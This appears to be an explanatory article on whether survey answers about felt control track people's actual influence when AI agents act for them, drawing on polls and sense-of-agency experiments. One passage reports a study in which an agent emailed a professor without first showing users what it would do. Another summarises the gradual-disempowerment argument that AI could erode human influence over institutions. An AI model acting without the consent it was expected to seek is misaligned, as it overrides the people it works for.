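# Can self-reported control show how much influence people have when AI acts for them?

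## What surveys of control ask, and what the answers are meant to show

Reported control is the answer a person gives when a survey asks how much control, choice or say they have over something, such as their life, their work or their government. Social scientists have collected these answers for decades. Epidemiologists use them to study stress at work, and political scientists use them to study why some citizens vote and others don't. Now that people have begun to hand tasks and decisions to AI systems, the answers might also show whether people are losing influence over what happens to them. That depends on how closely the answers follow actual influence, so influence needs a definition first.

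### Delegation and actual influence

Here, delegation means handing a task, or the authority to make decisions within it, to an AI system that then acts for the person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as more than splitting a job into pieces, because the delegator also transfers authority and responsibility. In this framework, acts of delegation differ in how freely the delegate may pursue sub-tasks, whether it is monitored continuously or only occasionally, and how easily its actions can be reversed.

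A woman decides to travel to her sister's wedding and asks an AI agent to book a train and a hotel. She gives it the date, the town and a budget. The agent compares trains, chooses a hotel, pays, and sends her the confirmation.

Actual influence is the degree to which an outcome would have been different had the person wanted something different. To find hers, one changes her wishes in imagination and looks at what happens to the booking. Had she wanted the morning train, she would have said so and the agent would have booked it, so her influence over the train is high. Had she wanted a small hotel away from the main road, she might well have ended up in the same chain hotel, because she never thought to mention it and the agent ranks hotels by price. Her influence over the hotel is low. (A booking that changed at random whenever she changed her mind would fit the letter of the definition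 and miss its point. The change has to follow the wish.)

Influence in this sense is different from getting what one wants. If the agent would have booked the chain hotel whatever she wanted, she had no influence over the choice, even if the hotel suits her perfectly. Delegation also does not always reduce influence. If she had booked for herself after a long day, she might have taken the first hotel on the page. An agent that asks her two good questions and then searches three hundred hotels can make the result depend more on her wishes than her own search would have. So counting the tasks people delegate does not show how much influence they have kept.

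Nobody can observe actual influence directly, because its definition depends on what would have happened, and only one of the imagined bookings takes place. Researchers have to estimate the rest from records or experiments, or ask her.

### The standard questions

Surveys have long asked people how much control they have over their lives, their work and politics. The World Values Survey, an international programme that began in 1981, asks about life as a whole. For work, many researchers use the Job Content Questionnaire, which the American sociologist Robert Karasek developed, and the European Social Survey also has an item. For politics, the American National Election Studies have put much the same statements to voters since the 1950s. These statements are about political efficacy, which has an internal side (the belief that one can understand and take part in politics) and an external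 side (the belief that government responds).

| Domain | Survey | What respondents rate | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life as a whole | World Values Survey | How much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their life turns out | 1 (no choice at all) to 10 (a great deal of choice) |
| Tasks at work | Job Content Questionnaire | "I have a lot of say about what happens on my job" | Four steps, strongly disagree to strongly agree |
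| Tasks at work | European Social Survey | How far management allows them to decide how their own daily work is organised | 0 (no influence) to 10 (complete control) |
| Government, external | American National Election Studies | "People like me don't have any say about what the government does" | Five steps, agree strongly to disagree strongly |
| Government, internal | American National Election Studies | Whether politics and government sometimes seem too complicated for a person like them to follow | Five steps, agree strongly to disagree strongly |

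These items were not written with AI agents in mind, and they are a poor fit for people who delegate to one. The European item is about what management allows. An employee who has handed her whole schedule to an agent with her manager's approval can truthfully answer 10, since management still lets her decide, even if she no longer does. The World Values Survey combines choice and control in one question, and the woman with three hundred hotels on offer has plenty of choice even if she has lost control. The political statement is about a group, "people like me". A single voter has almost no actual influence over national policy by the definition above, yet many voters disagree with the statement, probably because they take it to be about whether government listens.

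### Asking about AI directly

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked people about their control over AI itself. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on its survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. In that survey, 57% thought they had not too much control, or none, over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% thought they had some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. When asked whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, 61% said they would, 17% were comfortable with the amount they had, and 21% were not sure.

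The share who wanted more control had risen from 55% in 2024. Over the same year, the share who were not sure fell from 26% to 21%, while the share who were comfortable fell only from 19% to 17%. These changes fit undecided people making up their minds at least as well as they fit satisfied people losing control.

Control over *whether* AI is used, which is what the 57% lacked, is different from influence over what it then does. The woman with the wedding trip could stop using her agent tomorrow, so she has nearly full control over whether it is used, but she had almost no control over the choice of hotel. A man who uses no AI himself, but whose bank and insurer do, has no control over whether they use it, and he would be right to tick "none". Pew's figure probably reflects more people in his position than in hers, though the survey does not separate them. Expertise does not seem to make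 people feel in control. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) found that few AI experts, and few members of the public, claimed a great deal or quite a bit of control over AI in their lives.

Pew's general question about control does not appear in its published results from two later surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, and the general attitudes results in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) cover 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Pew notes that it is holding back some questions from both surveys, so it may have repeated this one without publishing the results.

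The closest thing to a repeat is a question about medicine in Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, which asked how much of a say people thought they had over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care. In response, 9% said a great deal, 8% quite a bit, 16% some, 34% not too much and 20% none, while 14% chose "not sure". *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 53% said they had little or no say and 63% wanted more.

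The difference between the 53% and the earlier 57% does not show that things improved. The medical question covered another domain, asked about "say" instead of "control", and offered a "not sure" option, while the published answers to the 2025 question add up to 100% without one. Without the unsure respondents, the 53% becomes about 62%. Many of those who did answer were judging their say over something that may not have happened to them, since Yam and colleagues also found that 46% of adults did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

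Some polls ask how important control is rather than how much of it people have, a difference that headlines easily blur. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten US adults said in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This answer expresses a wish, which people with plenty of control can hold as firmly as people with none.

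### Why anyone would treat the answers as an indicator

Interest in measuring human influence comes largely from an argument that people could lose it gradually, with few visible signs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this possibility with the better-known scenario of a sudden AI takeover. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so neither can ignore them for long.

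If AI became the more competitive option in most of these roles, firms that keep people in the loop would lose to firms that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as states that live on oil revenue have tended to listen less. Each step makes sense on its own, and no one needs to intend the result.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possibility that matters for measurement, which they call relative disempowerment. People might stay rich, or get richer, through ownership of capital or redistribution. Crime might fall, public services might improve, and elections would still take place. But a shrinking share of what happens would depend on what people want, and growth figures would not show the change.

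Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution corrects another, the problem can move elsewhere. If the economy drifts and the state responds by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.

The argument is theoretical and does not rest on any measurement of declining influence. It depends mainly on two premises. The first is that AI will replace people across nearly all functions, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. The second is that institutions have behaved decently mainly because they needed people. Readers who think law and habit do much to keep institutions decent, whether or not they need people, will find the conclusion less alarming, and nothing in the paper requires them to change their minds. But the disagreement is partly about facts that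 somebody could track, and the paper calls for ways to "detect and quantify" disempowerment. It acknowledges that many of the systems in question have no outside reference point to measure against. It proposes metrics for the economy, culture and politics, none of which is a survey question about felt control.

Surveys are cheap and cover parts of life that no machine records, and some series go back decades. They also ask the people whose influence is at stake. But the argument concerns a world in which people are comfortable and well served while their influence falls, and such people may tell an interviewer that they feel in control.

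### From influence to a ticked box

A simple model makes the difficulty precise. Let *F* be a person's felt control over something at the moment of answering. Then

F = I + u − d + e

where *I* is actual influence and *u* is assistance inflation, the amount by which help from a machine raises felt control above actual influence. The term *d* is resignation deflation, the amount by which discouragement lowers felt control below actual influence. The last term, *e*, is noise: a bad night's sleep, a hasty reading of the question, whatever the interviewer asked just before. The respondent then compares *F* with a set of private cut-off points, or thresholds, and picks the category whose thresholds enclose it. A scale with five categories has four thresholds.

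The model is crude. It assumes that the terms add up, when in reality a thoroughly discouraged person may get no lift from a helpful machine. It also puts everything on one scale, which nobody carries around in their head. Still, it is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose that felt control runs from 0 to 100, that the thresholds lie at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and that noise is zero. Three invented people answer Pew's five-step question:

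| Person | Influence (I) | Inflation (u) | Deflation (d) | Felt control (F) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Not too much |
| Keen user of an AI agent | 10 | 25 | 5 | 30 | Not too much |
| Discouraged employee | 55 | 0 | 25 | 30 | Not too much |

These respondents tick the same box, although one has more than five times the influence of another. The answer can't distinguish them because it is one piece of information about three unknown quantities. A fourth unknown is the thresholds respondents use to choose between the options. For example, someone with an *F* of 45 who uses "some" only for values above 50 would also tick "not too much". Researchers can investigate these thresholds with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves.

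Real answers have the same ambiguity. The Associated Press poll quoted a truck driver in rural Minnesota who expects self-driving lorries to take over his route and who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This may be an exact report of a very low *I*. He may also be able to do something, through a union or a vote, but have stopped looking, in which case *d* is large.

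How much this matters depends on how the answer is used. The most demanding use is to read it as a level, taking 57% to show that most American adults actually have little control over whether AI is used in their lives. For that reading to hold, *u* and *d* must cancel on average, and "not too much" must correspond to some known amount of influence. Survey methodologists would ask for criterion validity, meaning agreement with an independent measure of actual control, but no one has published such a comparison for Pew's question.

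Random noise in people's answers tends to cancel out in an average, but it can change the percentage who report little or no control. Suppose felt control averages 50 across a population and follows a bell curve, and everyone below 40 reports little or no control. With a standard deviation of 10, about 16% fall below 40. If noisier answers raise the standard deviation to 20, about 31% do, even though nobody has lost any influence.

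A comparison between groups asks for less, since a bias that both groups share drops out. For groups A and B the difference in average felt control is

F(A) − F(B) = [I(A) − I(B)] + [u(A) − u(B)] − [d(A) − d(B)]

so what the comparison needs is equal inflation and deflation in the two groups, and equal thresholds. Methodologists call this measurement invariance. Pew's medical question shows how doubtful it can be. Yam and colleagues found that 60% of White adults reported little or no say over their providers' use of AI, against 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. On a literal reading, White patients have the least influence over their doctors. It is at least as likely that they expect more say and so mark the same situation lower, or that the groups differ in how they use the scale. The survey cannot decide between these readings.

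A trend compares the same population at two dates. It can be informative even if the level is wrong and different groups can't be compared, as long as inflation, deflation and thresholds hold steady. That assumption is reasonable for many subjects but not for delegation to AI, because the spread of AI assistance would itself change inflation. Suppose a person's influence falls from 50 to 35 over some years while inflation rises from 5 to 22 and deflation stays at 5. Felt control then goes from 50 to 52, and the person answers "some" both times. A survey meant to detect the loss of influence would show either no change or a slight gain in felt control.

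AI adoption has been so fast recently that it is hard to assume inflation is stable. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Pew changed the question in between from whether people had *ever used* a chatbot to whether they *ever use* one, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

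## How the feeling of control arises when a machine carries out the action

The model in the previous section breaks felt control into influence, inflation, deflation and noise, but it does not explain how the feeling arises. Psychologists study this feeling as the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. In most of their experiments, a person presses a key and a result follows within a second or two. Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent also presses keys, but the agent produces the result she cares about, perhaps an hour later.

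### Comparing the result with a prediction

According to the comparator account, people feel that they caused an event when it matches what their own movement led them to expect. Suppose a man pushes a computer mouse to the right. While his motor system sends the command to his hand, it also predicts what he will see and feel. If the cursor goes right, as predicted, the movement feels like his own. If the cursor goes left, it feels as if something else has taken over.

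Experiments that tamper with the result mostly support the account. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews several. In one, people steered a cursor with a joystick while the experimenters bent its path on the screen. Once the path deviated by more than 50 degrees, participants thought someone else was moving the cursor. In another, people felt they had caused an event they had nothing to do with, because it matched what they expected.

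The account is harder to apply to people who feel in control without moving. In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues dressed participants in a smock and had them keep their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing each movement in advance. Their motor systems had sent no command, so there was no motor prediction to compare with the movement.

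Asking an AI agent to book a hotel is closer to the smock than to the mouse. When the woman with the wedding trip types her request, her motor system can predict the letters that will appear on the screen but not which hotel she will get.

### Weighing several cues

Limerick and colleagues describe an account that covers both cases, called cue integration. On this view the sense of agency combines bodily signals with cues from the situation, and each cue counts for more the more reliable it is. Research on perception has a standard formula for this, which for two cues is

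A = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

Here *A* is the resulting sense of agency, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the values the cues indicate. Each cue's reliability, *r₁* or *r₂*, is one divided by the variance of its errors.

Suppose that 0 means "not my doing" and 100 means "entirely my doing", and that a person's bodily signals indicate 90 while the situation indicates 30. When she moves a mouse, her bodily signals have a typical error of 10, compared with 20 for the situation. They therefore get four fifths of the weight, and her sense of agency, *A*, is 78. When she sends a request to an agent, her bodily signals have little bearing on the result. If their typical error rises to 40, they get one fifth of the weight, and *A* falls to 42, even though both cues still have the same values. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these reliabilities for users of AI agents. But the formula implies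 that the less a person can learn about the result from her movements, the more her sense of agency depends on the situation.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews the situational cues that affect the feeling of control, including intention. People feel more control over an event if they had a matching thought shortly before it happened, which may be why the announcements in the smock experiment worked. They also feel more control when they have more options and when choosing is easier. In one experiment, a cue flashed too quickly for participants to notice, and they reported more control when it matched the key they then pressed. Greater involvement in a task also raises felt control. These findings have opposite implications for someone who delegates, since asking an agent is easy but leaves her with little involvement in what follows.

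Delay weakens the sense of agency even when a person has complete influence over the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014), 78 people pressed a key that always produced a tone and rated how confident they felt that the key press had produced it. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 7.0 in a task where the tone always came after 50 milliseconds and 5.9 in a task where the delay varied between 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. The tasks differed in other ways too, but Dewey and Knoblich attributed the drop to the delay. Even a delay of about a second is short compared with the time an AI agent may take to make a booking.

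Success is the cue most relevant to the rest of this subject. Pagliari and colleagues report that people who do well at a task rate their control higher, even when they know that much of their success comes from something else.

### The feeling and the judgement

Many researchers divide the sense of agency into two layers, following a proposal by the philosopher Matthis Synofzik and colleagues (summarised in Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012, *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*). The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective sense of whether one caused an event, and it draws mainly on bodily signals. People mostly notice it when it goes missing, as when a familiar door fails to open. The judgement of agency is a later conclusion about who or what caused the event, and it draws on beliefs, the social setting and knowledge of how the thing works.

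A survey question measures a person's judgement of control. So does a rating scale in a laboratory, even if the participant fills it in a second after pressing the key, because she has to reflect to answer. Survey questions are even further removed from the feeling of acting. When Pew asks how much control people have over whether AI is used in their lives, the question doesn't refer to any particular action, so respondents have to sum up months of events, many of which they did not see and some of which they only heard about. If the woman with the wedding trip had a feeling of agency when she sent her request, it was gone long before an interviewer called. She would answer from what she remembers and what she believes about AI.

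### Measuring the feeling through time

The feeling of agency is hard to ask about because the question makes people reflect. Researchers therefore look for a side effect of the feeling, most often intentional binding. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately press a key and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they are. When something moves their finger involuntarily, the interval seems longer than it is.

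Their method used a clock face on a screen, with a hand that went round once in about two and a half seconds. Participants reported where the hand was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. A simpler method, interval estimation, asks participants how many milliseconds passed between the two events. Researchers then compare estimates after a voluntary action with estimates for the same interval without one:

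binding = average estimate without voluntary action − average estimate after voluntary action

*The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency* (2020) reports typical figures from 60 participants. In one block of trials, they judged a 500-millisecond delay to last about 451 milliseconds on passive trials and 365 after their own action, so binding was 86 milliseconds. Both estimates were too short. People misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so a low estimate alone does not show that they felt in control, and researchers need to compare the two kinds of trial.

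### When the autopilot takes over

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method to find out what automation does to felt control. Their 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular skill in flying. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way, and then somebody or something had to change the heading. The autopilot always detected the conflict. The rest of the work was divided in four ways:

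| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| High | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

Participants then received a message saying whether the manoeuvre had worked. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press, and they estimated the delay. They completed nine trials at each level, and after each set of nine they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

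The more the autopilot did, the longer participants judged the delay to be and the lower their ratings were, with a difference at each step up in automation. After accounting for stable differences between people, the level of automation explained about 69% of the remaining variation in the estimates and 79% in the ratings. It had no reliable effect on estimates of the shortest delay. The sample was small, and the step to full automation is the hardest to interpret because participants no longer pressed the button themselves and timed the delay from a light and a sound instead. But the estimates also lengthened across the other three levels, where participants always pressed the button but did less beforehand as automation increased. Choosing a heading and setting it by hand seems to have strengthened their feeling that the result was theirs.

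Here, the less participants contributed, the less control they reported, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use self-reports to measure influence. However, participants knew exactly which steps the autopilot had taken over.

Small amounts of help may leave the feeling of control intact. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues had people click on targets with a mouse while a computer helped them aim. A tone followed each click after a random interval, which participants estimated. Limerick and colleagues report that binding was still present with mild help but much weaker with medium and high help, even though the computer correctly did what participants were trying to do. Participants were aware that the amount of help varied. This suggests a threshold between mild and medium help, but three levels are too few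 to locate it, and it may not apply to tasks other than aiming a mouse. Other experiments have found that help raises felt control, usually because it improves performance.

### Giving a command to a computer

The participants in these experiments shared a task with a machine, whereas a person who delegates gives an instruction and then steps back. Among people, delegation seems to weaken the feeling of agency. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) paired a leader with a follower. The leader pressed a button to start the sequence, and the follower then had to press a second button that caused the final result. The leaders' time estimates suggested a feeling of agency for the follower's action, but neither partner showed one for the final result.

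In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the follower with a computer. Their first experiment, run online, had usable data from 35 people. A key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the trials participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. On each trial they estimated the length of one of the three intervals. They underestimated the interval from key press to beep and overestimated the interval from voice to movement. Their error for the interval from beep to voice did not differ from zero.

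The beep between the command and the response was unnatural, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. The second experiment removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a small ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Among the 47 people analysed, binding did occur this time between the key press and the computer's spoken response, with estimates about 42 milliseconds too short. It did not occur between the response and the ghost's movement, where estimates were about 31 milliseconds too long, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether participants had chosen the direction made no difference to the estimates.

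After every 18 trials, Didion and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they had caused the ghost to move, on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who had used the arrow keys mostly said they had caused it. Those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not, whether the ghost happened to win or lose points.

The judgement of agency ratings reflected the difference in actual influence, as this report defines it, but binding did not. With the arrow keys, the ghost would have gone the other way if the player had wanted it to, whereas with the space bar the player controlled only when the ghost moved.

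There are reasons to be careful with the binding results. Didion and colleagues first used a regression to remove the effect of each interval's true length, and the errors left over normally average zero across all trials. So "too short" probably means short compared with participants' other estimates. They report that the raw errors showed a similar pattern. They also had no condition in which people moved the ghost directly, so they couldn't measure how much binding a person's own action would have produced in this game.

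Some of the binding in the ghost game may also have been missing because the final outcome was a movement on the screen, whereas the computer's response was a voice. Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, found that in people without a psychiatric diagnosis, binding occurred when a key press caused a tone but not when it caused a flash on the screen. This difference would not affect the ratings, because participants judged the same kind of movement in every condition.

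### From a key press to a prompt

If these results carried over to AI agents, the woman with the wedding trip might feel that the agent's first reply was her doing, since it appears as soon as she sends the request. She would have no such feeling about the booking. If someone asked her afterwards, though, she would say she had chosen the train but not the hotel. A survey with separate questions about the train and the hotel would therefore get accurate answers.

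But the players of the ghost game could judge their control correctly much more easily. They heard the computer repeat their command and saw the ghost obey it within a second. They either chose the direction or did not, whereas a prompt settles some features of the result and leaves others open. The woman receives a confirmation for one hotel and no record of how the agent ranked the others. To judge her influence correctly, she would have to think of requests she never made and work out what the agent would have done with them, which few people do after booking a trip. The ratings in the ghost game are best read as showing what people can judge when the evidence is in front of them.

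Time is another obstacle. Dewey and Knoblich cite studies that found binding at intervals of up to four seconds, but an agent may work for minutes or hours. Limerick and colleagues doubted that the method would suit activities such as robotic surgery, in which many small actions add up to a long-term goal. The way people give commands may also matter. In *Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015) compared voice commands with key presses in two experiments and found a weaker sense of agency with voice commands, which many people use with their assistants. Didion and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to personal agents, and say that this needs further study.

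A study of people using a real agent offers some evidence, though it did not measure the sense of agency. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students trusted it least when it had to email a professor, at 3.10 out of 5 on average, and this was also where they most wanted it to ask before acting, at 4.65. Several regretted that the agent had acted without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a success. So success does not always make people feel that things went as they wished. These students had watched the agent do something they could not undo, which probably made it hard to overlook that it had not asked permission. In a task with lower stakes, or one they had not watched, they might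 have looked only at the result.

### Could a timing test replace the survey?

People can talk themselves into the judgements they give in surveys, so an alternative is to measure the feeling of control by asking them to estimate a delay in milliseconds. Few participants would guess what the estimate is for, so they could hardly adjust it to please a researcher. The results from the flight simulator also look promising. Berberian and colleagues correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings of how much they had caused, across four levels of automation. The average correlation was −0.84, meaning that participants tended to say they had caused less when the delay seemed longer.

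That correlation shows that automation changes both measures in the same people, but not that people with stronger binding also report more control, which binding would need to do to replace surveys. Similarly, coffee may raise everyone's pulse and alertness, although people with a fast pulse are not generally more alert. With only four levels of automation per person, two measures that both change steadily with it are also almost certain to correlate strongly.

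Dewey and Knoblich tested whether people with stronger binding also gave higher ratings. Their 78 participants rated their confidence and also held down a key for as long as the interval between their key press and the tone had seemed to last. They did the same for the interval between two tones that the computer produced. Binding was strong on average, but its correlations with the ratings were between 0.08 and 0.21, and none was statistically significant. A second indirect measure, based on the finding that self-made tones seem quieter, did not correlate with the ratings either.

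Participants also filled in a locus of control questionnaire, which measures how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens in their lives. It is the closest measure in the experiment to the World Values Survey question about freedom of choice and control. Its scores had almost no correlation with binding or with the ratings. People's sense of control over life in general may therefore be a poor guide to how much control they claim over a particular act, although the act here was pressing a key that always worked, and most participants were fairly sure that it had.

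By a rough calculation, the null result for binding excludes a close link between binding and the confidence ratings, but not a moderate one. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Binding at 200 milliseconds correlated 0.72 with binding at 400, and the two confidence ratings correlated 0.33 with each other. If those figures stand in for the reliabilities, a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.49 and a true correlation of 0.4 as about 0.2. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so it would probably have detected the first but could easily have missed the second. Dewey and Knoblich add that binding and the ratings might agree better where it is less obvious who caused what, or with the clock method.

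Later work has mostly found the same. Vogel and colleagues gave about 80 people, half of them in-patients with major depression, a timing task and a questionnaire on their general sense of agency, and found no correlation in either group. *Measuring the Sense of Agency* (2020), which tests a French version of that questionnaire, notes that researchers have often found inconsistent or no correlations between the two kinds of measure. Moore and colleagues had already seen them diverge within one task. Their 20 participants pressed a key that produced a tone half of the time. After several tones in a row, binding grew stronger, but participants tended to expect the next tone less, like gamblers who believe their luck must turn. This is weaker evidence than the correlation studies because participants were asked about the next tone, not about control.

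Binding also varies widely between people. *Dopamine and sense of agency* (2019) measured it in about 200 people, some of whom used drugs, and found an average of 85 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 136. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the participants would show no binding, or its opposite, even though they had all caused the tones themselves. An average over many people could still be informative, but one person's score would give very little information.

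More seriously, binding may not measure agency at all. Vogel and colleagues describe growing evidence that it occurs whenever people believe one event caused another, even if they caused nothing themselves. It can also be absent when people did cause something. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants pressed a key alongside a hidden partner, either human or computer. When the partner was a computer, binding disappeared even on trials where participants knew they had produced the tone themselves. A timing test with that flaw would understate people's control when they act together with a machine, which is the situation that matters here. It would also require people to repeat an act with an immediate result dozens of times, which the questions about life, work and government do not involve.

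## How assistance makes people report more control than they have

There was no sign of assistance inflation, the *u* in the model of reported control, in the flight simulator experiment. But in other experiments, people felt more in control while their commands had less effect. The clearest of these used only a dot on a screen.

### Taking credit for success

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a white dot into a square in a corner of the screen as fast as they could. The dot moved at a constant speed, turning ten degrees clockwise with each press of the right key and ten degrees counterclockwise with each press of the left. It responded to a key after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. Long delays make the task hard because people press again before they have seen what the last press did.

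In half of the trials, the computer helped by ignoring any key press that would have turned the dot away when it was heading roughly towards the square. The researchers didn't tell the students about this help, only that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control. After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how much control they had felt over the dot.

The computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. At the two longer delays, students reached the square faster with this help and rated their control higher. At the shortest delay, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings, even though nearly a third of their presses did nothing. Only one student noticed that the dot often did not respond to key presses when it was heading for the square.

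Wen and colleagues fitted a path model to find out how the help had raised the ratings. Such a model splits the effect of one variable on another into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable. The help had no direct effect on the ratings (a coefficient of 0.00) and an effect of 0.13 through better performance. The researchers acknowledge that the model can't prove that performance caused the ratings, since both were outcomes of the experiment. Something besides performance also affected the ratings, because students felt less in control with help and a 400-millisecond delay than they did unaided at 100 milliseconds, even though they performed at least as well.

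The researchers' explanation is that people reason backwards from the result. Someone who controls a thing usually reaches her goal with it, so when she reaches her goal she concludes that she controlled the thing. This is sensible if nobody is helping. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the dot is obeying her and that it isn't. An obedient dot reaches the square quickly nine times in ten, and a disobedient one three times in ten. Once the dot has arrived quickly, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it obeyed her:

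P(obeyed | quick) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If a helper brings even a disobedient dot to the square quickly nine times in ten, the 0.3 becomes 0.9. The probability that the student controls the dot then drops back to 0.5, because a quick arrival is equally likely whether or not she controls it. If she doesn't know about the helper, she still estimates 0.75. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that she can overstate her control even when her reasoning is sound.

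In a 1965 experiment, the psychologists Herbert Jenkins and William Ward had people press buttons, watch whether a light marked "Score" came on, and estimate how much control they had. Jenkins and Ward had fixed in advance how much the buttons affected the light. People's estimates followed how often the light came on, regardless of how much control they actually had. They claimed some control even when the buttons did nothing.

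It is less obvious that Wen's students were wrong. Wen and colleagues count the ignored key presses and conclude that actual control fell by about 42%, but an ignored key press is not the same as lost influence. Many of the presses the computer ignored were probably overcorrections, and without them the dot did more of what the student meant it to do. If she rated the dot by how well it followed her intentions rather than her key presses, she had some reason to give it a higher rating. She did lose influence over where the dot went, because the helper would have kept her from turning away from the square if she had decided halfway to visit another corner. But she wanted to reach the square and never tried to go anywhere else, so she could not know how little say she had over the destination.

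### A message that says "Success"

In the dot experiment, students who did well had also seen the dot move well. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe separated the announcement of success from performance in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (2018). Their 22 volunteers steered a similar dot to a square that switched between white and blue at random moments. The screen showed "Success" if the square was white when the dot arrived and "Fail" if it was blue. The volunteers could hardly time their arrival, and on average they got about 50 successes and 48 failures. Successful and failed trials took equally long and needed equally many key presses, but the volunteers rated their control over the dot higher after a success.

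The gap was wider with four obstacles on the screen than with one. With more obstacles, the volunteers claimed more control over their successes and less over their failures, which looks like the familiar habit of taking credit for success at a hard task and blaming failure on the difficulty.

There was no neutral message, so the experiment can't show whether "Success" raised the ratings or "Fail" lowered them. Oishi and colleagues had also told the volunteers, falsely, that the dot might ignore some of their key presses, which gave them an excuse when they failed, and no machine helped them with the task. The result is still relevant to AI agents, which often report back in much the same way. The woman with the wedding trip gets a message that her hotel booking is complete. If she reacts as the volunteers did, she will feel more control over the booking than if she had been told the hotel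 was full, even though she typed the same request.

### How much help it takes

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, increased the help in steps until the person contributed nothing. They ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a wide bar, which moved unpredictably and kept changing its width. Without telling them, the computer shrank the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed share:

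error on the screen = (1 − a) × participant's own error

Here *a* is the level of automation. At 90%, a participant who pushed the cursor 100 pixels off centre would see it move only 10. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done.

| Automation | Error on the screen for 100 pixels of own error | Felt control, compared with no help | Rated performance, compared with no help |
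|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 pixels | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower | Higher |
| Full | None | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues summarise this as felt control that grows with automation and declines beyond 90%. Their comparisons support a weaker claim, because only 33% automation produced reliably higher ratings than unaided control. More surprisingly, at 90% automation participants' own input could move the cursor only a tenth as far as without help, yet they reported about as much control as when unaided. With 30 people per experiment, the study could have missed a small drop, but it is very unlikely to have missed one in proportion to the lost influence.

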